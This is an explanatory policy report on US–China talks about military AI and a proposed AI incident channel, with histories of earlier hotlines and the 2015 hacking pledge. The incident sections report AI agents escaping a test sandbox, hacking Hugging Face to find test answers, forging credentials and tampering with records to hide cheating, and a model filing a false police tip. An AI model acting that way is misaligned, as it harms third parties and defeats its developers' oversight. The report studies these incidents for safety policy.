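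Trump and Xi probably discussed the subject. American diplomats told the Geneva conference the same thing, and Xi's remark about human control is at least compatible with Bessent's report. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work. The White House published the wording of the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, whereas a future president who wanted to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding would have to start from what was said in a television interview.

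Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that he agreed with the aim. He said China's armed forces hope to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless governments define which decisions must remain with humans. Liao added that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war. American and Chinese experts have been writing such scenarios in their unofficial talks since 2019, and officials could build on that work.

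It is unclear whether officials also held the AI exchange that both governments had promised for November. They may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or elsewhere that month. The Chinese account of the presidents' meeting mentions no such session, and Bessent afterwards highlighted the military understanding, not the exchange of testing methods he had predicted. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could still work together on safeguards. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

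### What the dates show

| What the leaders promised or discussed | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI (Woodside, November 2023) | A meeting in Geneva, May 2024 | Six months |
| A second round after Geneva | None before Biden left office | Lapsed |
| An emergency link for AI (Woodside, November 2023) | An agreement to set one up, September 2026 | Two years and ten months |
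| A government dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | Officials discuss AI in New York, September 2026 | Four months |
| Another AI exchange by November (Washington, September 2026) | The presidents discuss AI in Shenzhen; unclear whether officials held the exchange | Eight weeks to Shenzhen |

The eighteen-month gap makes the official channel look slower overall than it was when both governments were trying. After the Mythos announcement, they agreed on an incident channel in less than six months. But the gap still counts, because a channel that depends on two presidents can stop whenever one of them loses interest.

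All the public commitments on AI came out of meetings between the leaders. The Geneva meeting, which officials held without the leaders, produced none, and the New York talks led to an announcement only when the presidents met a few days later. Progress has therefore depended on how often the leaders meet, which was unusually often in 2026. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and expected to meet again in Miami in December. With only one summit that year, or none, officials would probably have had much less to announce.

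Follow-up on trade has also been slow. The Beijing summit in May also led to a Board of Trade, which first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Six months after the summit, the governments had still not announced when they would start reducing tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods. Trade officials do, however, already know what a tariff is and which ministry collects it, while the two governments have yet to say publicly what counts as an AI incident.

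Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one to two years and to produce several layers of technical exchanges and limited confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI about two years after agreeing to create it, so Washington and Beijing were clearly quicker to open talks in 2024. They have less of an advantage in what they have agreed. The experts on autonomous weapons took far longer, but they agreed on a text that requires human judgement and control. Trump and Xi dealt with a closely related subject in less than an hour, and neither government has yet said which decisions they meant.

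## How would an AI incident channel work?

Washington and Beijing each described their incident channel in a single sentence when they announced it in September 2026. Bessent had said it was meant for AI incidents that could threaten national security but had not explained how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In November, The Straits Times carried comments from an investor who was still asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

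A company must first notice that something has gone wrong and tell its government. An agency then decides whether the event is serious enough to mention to the other country, and officials approve a warning. The other government checks that the warning is genuine, and experts on both sides try to work out what happened. Both countries have some of the people and rules they would need for this, but neither has all of them.

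### The break-in at Hugging Face

Such a warning might concern an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, on computers it had tried to cut off from the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes how AI agents built on the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programs. The agents went looking for the answers to their tests, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, and copied four private collections of code.

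Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. Its staff could see that an AI system had run the attack but not whose it was, and they reported it to the police. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, when its investigators found login credentials the agents had collected. The investigators asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced after the break-in.

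OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using a makeshift message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents again, but they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found a much more serious compromise and took the affected software offline, but hacking tests resumed on 7 July and agents were on the internet again the next day.

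This was an accident between two American companies. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, as saying, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." Chinese officials would probably be just as suspicious of an American AI agent inside a Chinese company's systems. Such incidents have already crossed borders. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that this kind of unauthorised access is a likely trigger for a US–China warning.

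### How long does a company take to notice?

Five days after the Hugging Face break-in ended, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in or buying anything, but not submitting forms. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description.

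Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide, but it was marked as spam and no detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police did not know about it until then. Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved government agencies.

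Almost nine-tenths of the delay over the false tip came before anybody at Anthropic knew there was something to report, and no hotline could have shortened that part. A false tip in a spam folder is far too trivial for a channel between Washington and Beijing, but more serious incidents have also gone unnoticed. In July Anthropic began reviewing records of its hacking tests and found that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic stopped all such tests on the day the review began, at least twelve weeks after the earliest cases in April.

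### Telling the government

A company that learns of an AI incident may not have to tell the national government. Triolo thinks the US and China would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, who proposed a voluntary US–China channel, also find incident reporting underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because waiting for better reporting could take too long.

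California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The state office doesn't conduct foreign policy, so somebody would still have to pass the report to Washington.

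The law's definition is also fairly narrow. According to the law firm O'Melveny, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, and the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tampered with records to hide their cheating, so lawyers could probably argue either way about whether the break-in counts.

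American companies also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's slides in NIST's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident response* cover weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Forum does not take part in mandatory incident reporting.

China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, assesses the security of AI models before companies release them. This power over companies should make it easier for Beijing to demand a report, but a company may still hesitate to give bad news to the agency that decides whether it can release its next model.

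*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices governments have to make about incident reporting rules, including whether reporting is compulsory, whether the person reporting can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. The last would matter a great deal for an incident channel, because a company that expects its report to end up in Beijing or Washington may describe the incident less frankly or put off deciding that it was an incident.

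### The expertise-authority gap

The next step is to judge how serious the event is. Asia Society calls the main obstacle the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who can test models mostly lack authority, and the agencies with authority can't test them.

On the American side, CAISI has voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its test results. The National Security Agency has far more influence and its own AI expertise, but as a spy agency it would be an odd choice for exchanging information with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models under top-secret conditions since April 2024, but those tests focus on nuclear and radiological risks.

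An executive order of June 2026 tries to bring some of these bodies together. It has security agencies and CAISI develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and companies may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. This could help officials understand a model that later causes an incident. But because the test is classified, the United States could hardly offer it to China as a shared definition of a dangerous model.

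China's nearest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025. This network of existing institutions does no testing itself, but several of its members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis from May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. But nobody in the network has authority to negotiate for China. The foreign ministry has that authority, but it lacks the technical staff to judge an incident and the rank to give orders to the relevant agencies.

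The gap looks much the same from Beijing. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) uses the same phrase and adds that companies and universities hold much of the knowledge. Xiao would therefore start small, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

Lack of expertise could cause trouble during an incident, even though it doesn't explain well why the two governments stopped talking in 2025. An official who hears that an agent has "escaped" needs to know whether it opened a web page or can now copy itself to other computers. If that official has to find a tester, who then has to find someone with permission to call China, they could lose most of a day.

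### Who sends the message, and who answers?

Neither government has publicly named an office to run the channel. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with CAISI supplying the technical knowledge. The department already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre, where a diplomat is director and a military officer is deputy. An AI version could have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

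For China, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the CAC, or the CAC in the lead. Putting the CAC in charge would bring the message closer to technical staff. It would also bring the message closer to the top leadership, because Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role on the party commission above the CAC. But the CAC also controls what people in China may read online, and some American officials would surely dislike sending it details of a security failure.

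Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel out of military hands because quarrels between the two countries tend to disrupt military contacts. They also consider the existing lines too slow. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice.

The receiver must also be sure who is calling. In July OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's own systems, so a channel for reporting escaped agents should not depend on computers those agents might reach. The two offices could agree on codes in advance and confirm any urgent message by calling back a person they already know. Regular exchanges about minor matters, which Elmgren and Koh recommend, would show whether these measures work. Getting an answer during a political crisis is a separate, long-standing problem.

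Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

### Finding out what happened

A first warning can cover which systems are affected and whether the agent has stopped, but explaining why the incident happened takes much longer. METR, a group that tests AI systems, wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived people and whether their training had encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR estimates a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

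Investigators also need AI models that will analyse attack data. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Xiao writes that the Chinese model helped to contain the incident. Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis, but a Chinese model was still the most useful one available in an American emergency.

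OpenAI let METR and another American group, Redwood Research, study its agents' behaviour. OpenAI and the US government seem unlikely to give Chinese investigators the same access. More realistically, each country could investigate its own companies and answer the other's questions. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, includes such a review in its plan for a standing dialogue, which would also settle definitions and notification procedures before an incident. The dialogue could at least help the two countries' experts get to know each other. According to Asia Society, CAISI and other American officials have not yet engaged seriously with China's AI safety specialists.

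### An invented example: the hospital network

Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on incidents such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing escapes its test environment and disables the network of several hospitals in a Chinese city, forcing them to turn ambulances away.

The hours below are invented, except for three in the "badly prepared" column. The week for detection is roughly how long OpenAI took to detect the Hugging Face break-in after it ended. The 24 hours for reporting is California's limit when lives are at risk, and the 48 hours for delivery is the notice required for the military telephone link.

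| Step | Well prepared | Badly prepared |
|---|---|---|
| The company traces the attack to its own agent | 6 hours | 168 hours |
| It tells the government | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| An agency judges how serious it is | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Officials approve a message | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| The Chinese side receives and checks it | 1 hour | 48 hours |
| Total before China has a confirmed warning | 15 hours | 288 hours, or 12 days |

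In the worse case, Chinese officials have twelve days to reach their own conclusion about who attacked their hospitals. Even if American officials approved the message instantly and China received it at once, the warning would still take nine days.

China could do better by asking, because the hospitals know immediately that something is wrong, even if nobody in America does. Suppose Chinese officials take 4 hours to send a question with the times and internet addresses involved, and the Americans take 3 hours to check it and pass it to the leading AI companies. The companies then spend 8 hours searching their records, and officials take another 3 to approve an answer. China would hear back after 18 hours.

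Something close to this happened in July. OpenAI recognised its own agents when it compared credentials with Hugging Face, which had also found an OpenAI computer's name in its evidence. Being able to ask questions may therefore be more useful than a promise to send warnings, but asking works only if companies search their records and admit what they find.

### How serious is serious enough?

A threshold can depend on the harm an event has done or on how dangerous it looks. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The hospital case would clearly qualify, but the Hugging Face intrusion might not, since the company dealt with it itself.

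Francesca Gomez and colleagues would act earlier. Their *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) sets out eight tests. The first two discard events that AI did not cause and those outside its scope, such as military uses. The third calls for an immediate international response in three situations, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- An AI system has helped someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
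- Somebody has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- The developer has lost control of a model.

The remaining tests cover patterns of related events, how severe and widespread the harm is, whether it is irreversible, and near misses. Each event falls into one of three groups: "escalate", "alert", which means sharing information or offering help, or "discard". The Hugging Face incident would probably have counted as a loss of control and therefore been escalated.

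Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* why waiting for proof of harm is risky. A developer can see that someone has stolen its model, but not what the thief is doing with it. By the time the harm is visible, it may be too late to contain it. They also found that some influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, so even a very low threshold for company reports would miss them.

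A lower threshold also lets through more false alarms, though. In an invented example, suppose companies report 1,000 events to their government in a year, and 10 of them are real dangers to the other country, but officials can't be sure which 10. A strict threshold lets through 6 of the real dangers and 1% of the other 990 events. Looser thresholds let through more of the real dangers, but also 4% or 10% of the other events.

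| Threshold | Real dangers reported | False alarms | Total warnings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 of 10 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Medium | 8 of 10 | 40 | 48 | 17% |
| Low | 9 of 10 | 99 | 108 | 8% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches three more real dangers and adds 89 false alarms, or about 30 for each danger. That could be worthwhile if the danger is a disabled power grid. But officials who receive two warnings a week, nearly all of them false, will soon stop reading them carefully.

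The governments could use both thresholds. In this example, the 16 warnings that pass the stricter one would go out at once, and the other 92 could wait for a routine exchange between experts. Elmgren and Koh also propose several tiers of use. The routine messages would also keep the line in working order.

### Accident or attack?

Even a prompt warning might be a lie, because a government could attack the hospitals deliberately and then report an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

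Keeping accusations out of the channel, as Elmgren and Koh want, would stop it from becoming another place to argue. But Chinese officials would first want to know whether what happened to the hospitals was deliberate, and calling it an accident already answers that question. The channel could instead carry facts that help them judge for themselves, such as when the agent started, what task it had and which addresses it used.

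Some of those facts would be hard to fake. Hugging Face had its own record of the attack, which OpenAI could not have altered. OpenAI had also told another company, JFrog, about a flaw its agents had exploited on 6 July, before the break-in. Evidence held by outsiders or created before the trouble started is more convincing than logs that a government hands over later.

Actions also help if a guilty government would be reluctant to take them. Suppose Chinese officials at first think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect an innocent American government to shut down the agent and share detailed records 90% of the time, and a guilty one to do so 30% of the time. If the Americans do both, Chinese officials should raise their estimate of the chance that it was an accident from 50% to 75%, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. If a guilty government would do these things just as often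 as an innocent one, Chinese officials would learn nothing from them.

A one-in-four chance of an attack on hospitals is still high. The exchange would allow time for an investigation, which may be enough to prevent retaliation that night. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants agreed contacts and incident categories, and likewise expects them to help most early in a crisis, when facts and intentions are unclear.

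### What to keep secret, and whether to include companies

A useful warning can also give away secrets. If the Americans had warned China about the July agents, they might have revealed an unreleased OpenAI model and a flaw in widely used software that hackers could exploit until JFrog fixed it. Triolo thinks how long a channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

The first message could probably leave most of that out. Someone defending a hospital needs to know which addresses to block and whether the agent is still running, but not how the company trained it. A software flaw is harder to handle, because describing it helps the defenders but also gives their government a new way to break into other people's computers. It is usually safest to tell the software's maker first and send the other government a way to block the attack, unless the attack is spreading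 too quickly to wait.

Companies have the most to lose from such disclosures, and The Straits Times identifies them as a missing element of the proposed system. Godek and Elmgren would give industry representatives a place in one of their subgroups. That seems sensible for agreeing on formats and rehearsing, but there are good reasons not to let companies decide what to send. A company facing a lawsuit or a fall in its share price has an interest in calling an incident minor, and OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over Hugging Face.

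Officials would still need the companies, because only the companies have the records. As a workable compromise, each leading developer could keep someone on call to search those records at the government's request, while officials decide what to tell the other country. This would cost little, but in the United States it would require either a new law or the companies' consent.

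## How well have earlier direct channels between states worked?

A warning about an escaped AI agent is useless if nobody on the other side answers. The United States has had direct channels with Moscow since 1963 and with Beijing since 1998, and their records differ widely. Soviet admirals kept meeting American admirals after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls after an aircraft collision in 2001, and they refused a call in 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

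### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message in which Khrushchev proposed a settlement. By the time American officials had drafted a reply, a tougher message had arrived.

The idea of a faster link between Washington and Moscow predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested it to American officials. Washington made a formal proposal in April 1962 and Moscow submitted a draft treaty that June, but the talks then stalled. They moved quickly after the crisis. The United States presented its proposal again in December, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and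 operators sent the first test message on 30 August.

The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a red telephone. Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* describes a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier in case the cable failed. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other translated the message. Both governments preferred text because leaders on a telephone would have had to react to a hurried translation. Operators tested the line every hour, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. For these tests, the Americans often sent baseball scores, and the Soviets sent passages from Russian literature.

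The two leaders first used the line in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, none longer than 500 words. The most useful exchange came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack so that the Soviets would not misread the movements of the American fleet. Kosygin passed the news to Egypt, then told Johnson he had done so.

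The line worked less well for negotiation. Neither leader used it in the three weeks before the war, when it might have done the most good. The teleprinter could send a message in minutes, but the governments at each end still took hours to handle one. On 6 June, the Soviet leadership's message was sent about ten hours after they had decided on it. Johnson's reply reached Moscow 43 minutes after the two countries' UN ambassadors had begun a meeting on the same subject, so the American ambassador had to tell his Soviet counterpart what was in it.

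On 10 June Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. The Americans made no threat in return and told Moscow that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and was about to stop. A KGB officer had orders to find out informally how Washington would respond if Soviet forces intervened, but the exchange was over by the time he asked an American official at lunch. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline can push leaders to decide before the information they need arrives from slower sources.

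This criticism is fair, although Johnson's calm replies reached Moscow as quickly as Kosygin's threat had reached Washington. The evidence is also thin, because Simon and Simon count only eleven known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War, and scholars can easily read the messages from only this one.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow has lasted because the two governments kept updating its equipment. They agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits and in 1984 to add a fax link, and they have used email since 2008.

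### Incidents at Sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other and sometimes collided. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit to Moscow.

The agreement sets rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft and a procedure for each navy to follow when it has a complaint. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides give three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, send information about incidents through their naval attachés, and meet every year to review what happened. In 1973 they added a promise not to make simulated attacks on each other's civilian ships.

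Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The agreement probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since relations between Washington and Moscow were improving anyway. The years after 1979, when relations were much worse, are a better test of its effect.

In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the Incidents at Sea (IncSea) agreement six times in eight days, and reported two more incidents before the end of the month. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the head of the navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow on 12 May. But M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued that the review was the proper place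 to complain about violations, and that the Soviets could call a postponement a breach of the agreement.

The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the usual lavish excursions. Its hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The officers at these meetings could change how their own forces behaved. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when the Americans complained about a pattern of harassment, "those practices stopped". The Soviets disliked how American fighters approached their bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures.

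The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not prevent every confrontation. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes how the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery work after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea. The two navies still kept up their reviews of the agreement. According to the U.S. Navy, they missed 2020 because of the pandemic and met again afterwards. Nobody expected a celebration when the agreement turned fifty in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine.

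### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow handle routine messages that don't need a president's attention. Members of the US Congress proposed the American one in 1982. The two governments signed an agreement in September 1987, and the centers began work on 1 April 1988.

The center in Washington belongs to the State Department, while the one in Moscow belongs to the defence ministry. The American staff work around the clock, sending and receiving inspection notices, data about nuclear forces and warnings of large exercises. They used fax machines, with encryption keys kept on floppy disks, until they switched to encrypted email in 1995. By 2016 the American center was exchanging information under 14 agreements with more than 55 governments and international organisations, according to the blog article *Obama used a cybersecurity link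 for the first time to warn Russia* (2016).

One of those agreements was New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute puts the number of notices under this treaty alone at hundreds a year. Even 300 a year would mean a message on most working days, so the staff knew the line worked and who was at the other end.

The American center still exists, though it presumably has less to do since New START expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) mentions a bill that would write the center into law. Russian officials say they remain committed to missile launch notices and nuclear crisis communication.

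It is hard to say how much danger these notices have prevented. If Russia gives notice of a missile test, American officers have no reason to be alarmed by it, but nobody can know whether they would have been alarmed without the notice.

### A cyber line, and one serious use of it

In 2013 Washington and Moscow set up something quite close to an AI incident channel, but for hacking. Presidents Obama and Putin announced it on 17 June, at a summit in Northern Ireland. It had three parts:

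- The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory.
- Officials could send formal questions about an incident through the risk reduction centers.
- A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

The link through the risk reduction centers became known as the cyber hotline. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, found that neither government had used it before that autumn. The White House sent its first message on 31 October, more than three years after the announcement and eight days before the vote.

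The Obama administration had already warned Moscow several times. The director of the Central Intelligence Agency raised the matter by telephone in August, Obama confronted Putin in person in September, and on 7 October the Russian ambassador received a written message to pass to Putin. The Russians had often objected that Washington was not using standard official channels. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, saw the hotline as a way to answer that objection without raising tensions.

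The American message mentioned attempts to scan state election systems. It also said, according to NBC Philadelphia, that "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." One senior intelligence official thought the message was "muddled" because it did not say what would happen if Russia continued.

Russia did reply. The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, but only three had any substance. The Americans sent further technical details. Russia denied any connection with the hacking and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

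Some American officials thought the warning had worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2016) repeats anonymous officials' claim that Russia toned down its activity because of the hotline message. CyberScoop reported that James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress the activity "seemed to have curtailed". But the hotline message came after a series of private warnings and a public accusation, and Russia may by then have finished most of what it wanted to do. The White House itself believed Obama had already delivered the warning to Putin in September.

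The governments had designed the line for activity that one of them might mistake for an attack, but American intelligence had concluded that the activity in this case was deliberate and came from Moscow. If so, the Russians had no misunderstanding to clear up and could issue a denial with little consequence. An AI channel would probably be no better at stopping a deliberate attack.

### When China didn't answer

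The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in April 1998 and opened it that June. That year they also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Both were in place on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane off the island of Hainan.

The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials called their Chinese contacts, but for hours nobody answered. China held the 24 crew members for eleven days.

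The US and Chinese militaries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

The refusal in 2023 suggests that Beijing treats a call partly as a sign of good relations and withholds it when the other side has behaved badly, but Washington wants to call when relations are bad. The silence in 2001 may have had a simpler cause, since an officer who spoke before party leaders had agreed on an account of the collision could have contradicted it. Chinese officers have also long objected to safety rules for close encounters because they think the rules make it easier for the United States to keep spying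 near their coast. The Soviet navy had less reason to object because it was shadowing American ships too.

South Korea has had similar trouble using its hotlines to China. The two countries' navies and air forces set them up in 2008 but, according to the Arms Control Association, reportedly used them only a handful of times and never rehearsed with a simulated crisis.

Military talks between Washington and Beijing were going better in November 2026. A working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under the maritime agreement, where they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and chose topics for 2027. They had also met in Hawaii in May. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes these meetings as carrying out what the two presidents had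 agreed.

These meetings are beginning to resemble the American and Soviet naval reviews, but they have taken place in a good year for relations. Even then, China tested a missile from a submarine on 6 July and reportedly gave the United States little advance notice, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington and Beijing have discussed regular launch notices but never agreed on them, so no bilateral rule required China to give more notice.

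### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. This promise is a harder test of direct diplomacy than a hotline, because China had to stop doing something it profited from.

The final bargaining was quick, although Obama had raised the subject with Xi in June 2013. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing secrets from American companies. At the end of August 2015, shortly before Xi's first state visit, the press reported that Washington was preparing sanctions. According to *A New Old Threat*, by Adam Segal and Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations, Beijing then sent one of the party's highest-ranking officials to negotiate, and the presidents announced the deal less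 than four weeks after the first reports.

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, reviewed 72 hacking groups that the company believed were based in China or worked for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them on American networks. The number of networks under active attack fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

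Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, said that the espionage had fallen by 90% in two years and that China appeared to be keeping its pledge. FireEye gave the pledge less credit, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. McClatchy (2018) gives FireEye's figures as 72 concurrent hacking attempts at the peak in 2013, fewer than 30 in the months before the agreement, and as few as six afterwards. The total fall was therefore 66, and at least 42 of that, or nearly two-thirds, came before the agreement.

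Other explanations are possible. Xi may have been bringing the army's hackers under tighter control. His anti-corruption campaign discouraged officers from using state equipment for private work, and at the end of 2015 he moved military hacking into a new force. Embarrassment may also have played a part, since a 2013 report had traced years of corporate theft to a particular army unit, and more such reports followed. FireEye considers both explanations important, but it had published the 2013 report and so had some interest in the idea that exposure works.

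American officials preferred to credit their own pressure for the decline. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* describes the argument that it resulted from the charges against the five officers, which John Carlin, then a senior Justice Department official, had helped to bring. The decline began around the time of the charges, but the timing fits Xi's reforms almost as well, because he had taken charge of a new party group on internet security that February.

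The hackers may also have become harder to catch. Segal and Laskai write that China was moving this work from easily detected army units to more skilled operators in the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service. A security company would then see fewer break-ins even if the amount of theft hardly changed. According to an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, the number of attacks is the wrong measure, and the damage to American economic interests matters more.

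Hacking continued during the quiet period. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Several of the intruders were after navigation software or other technology with military uses, and the agreement did not clearly forbid stealing secrets for national security. In many cases FireEye saw the hackers get in but did not see them take anything. To prove a violation, Washington would have had to show that China stole a file and meant to help a company with it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) still found fairly little evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the agreement's terms.

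By 2018 American officials had mostly lost patience. William Evanina, head of US counterintelligence, told reporters in July that the agreement had produced only a "lull", according to Defense One (2018). FireEye had reported a surge in attacks on cloud providers, telecommunications companies and law firms that spring. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement.

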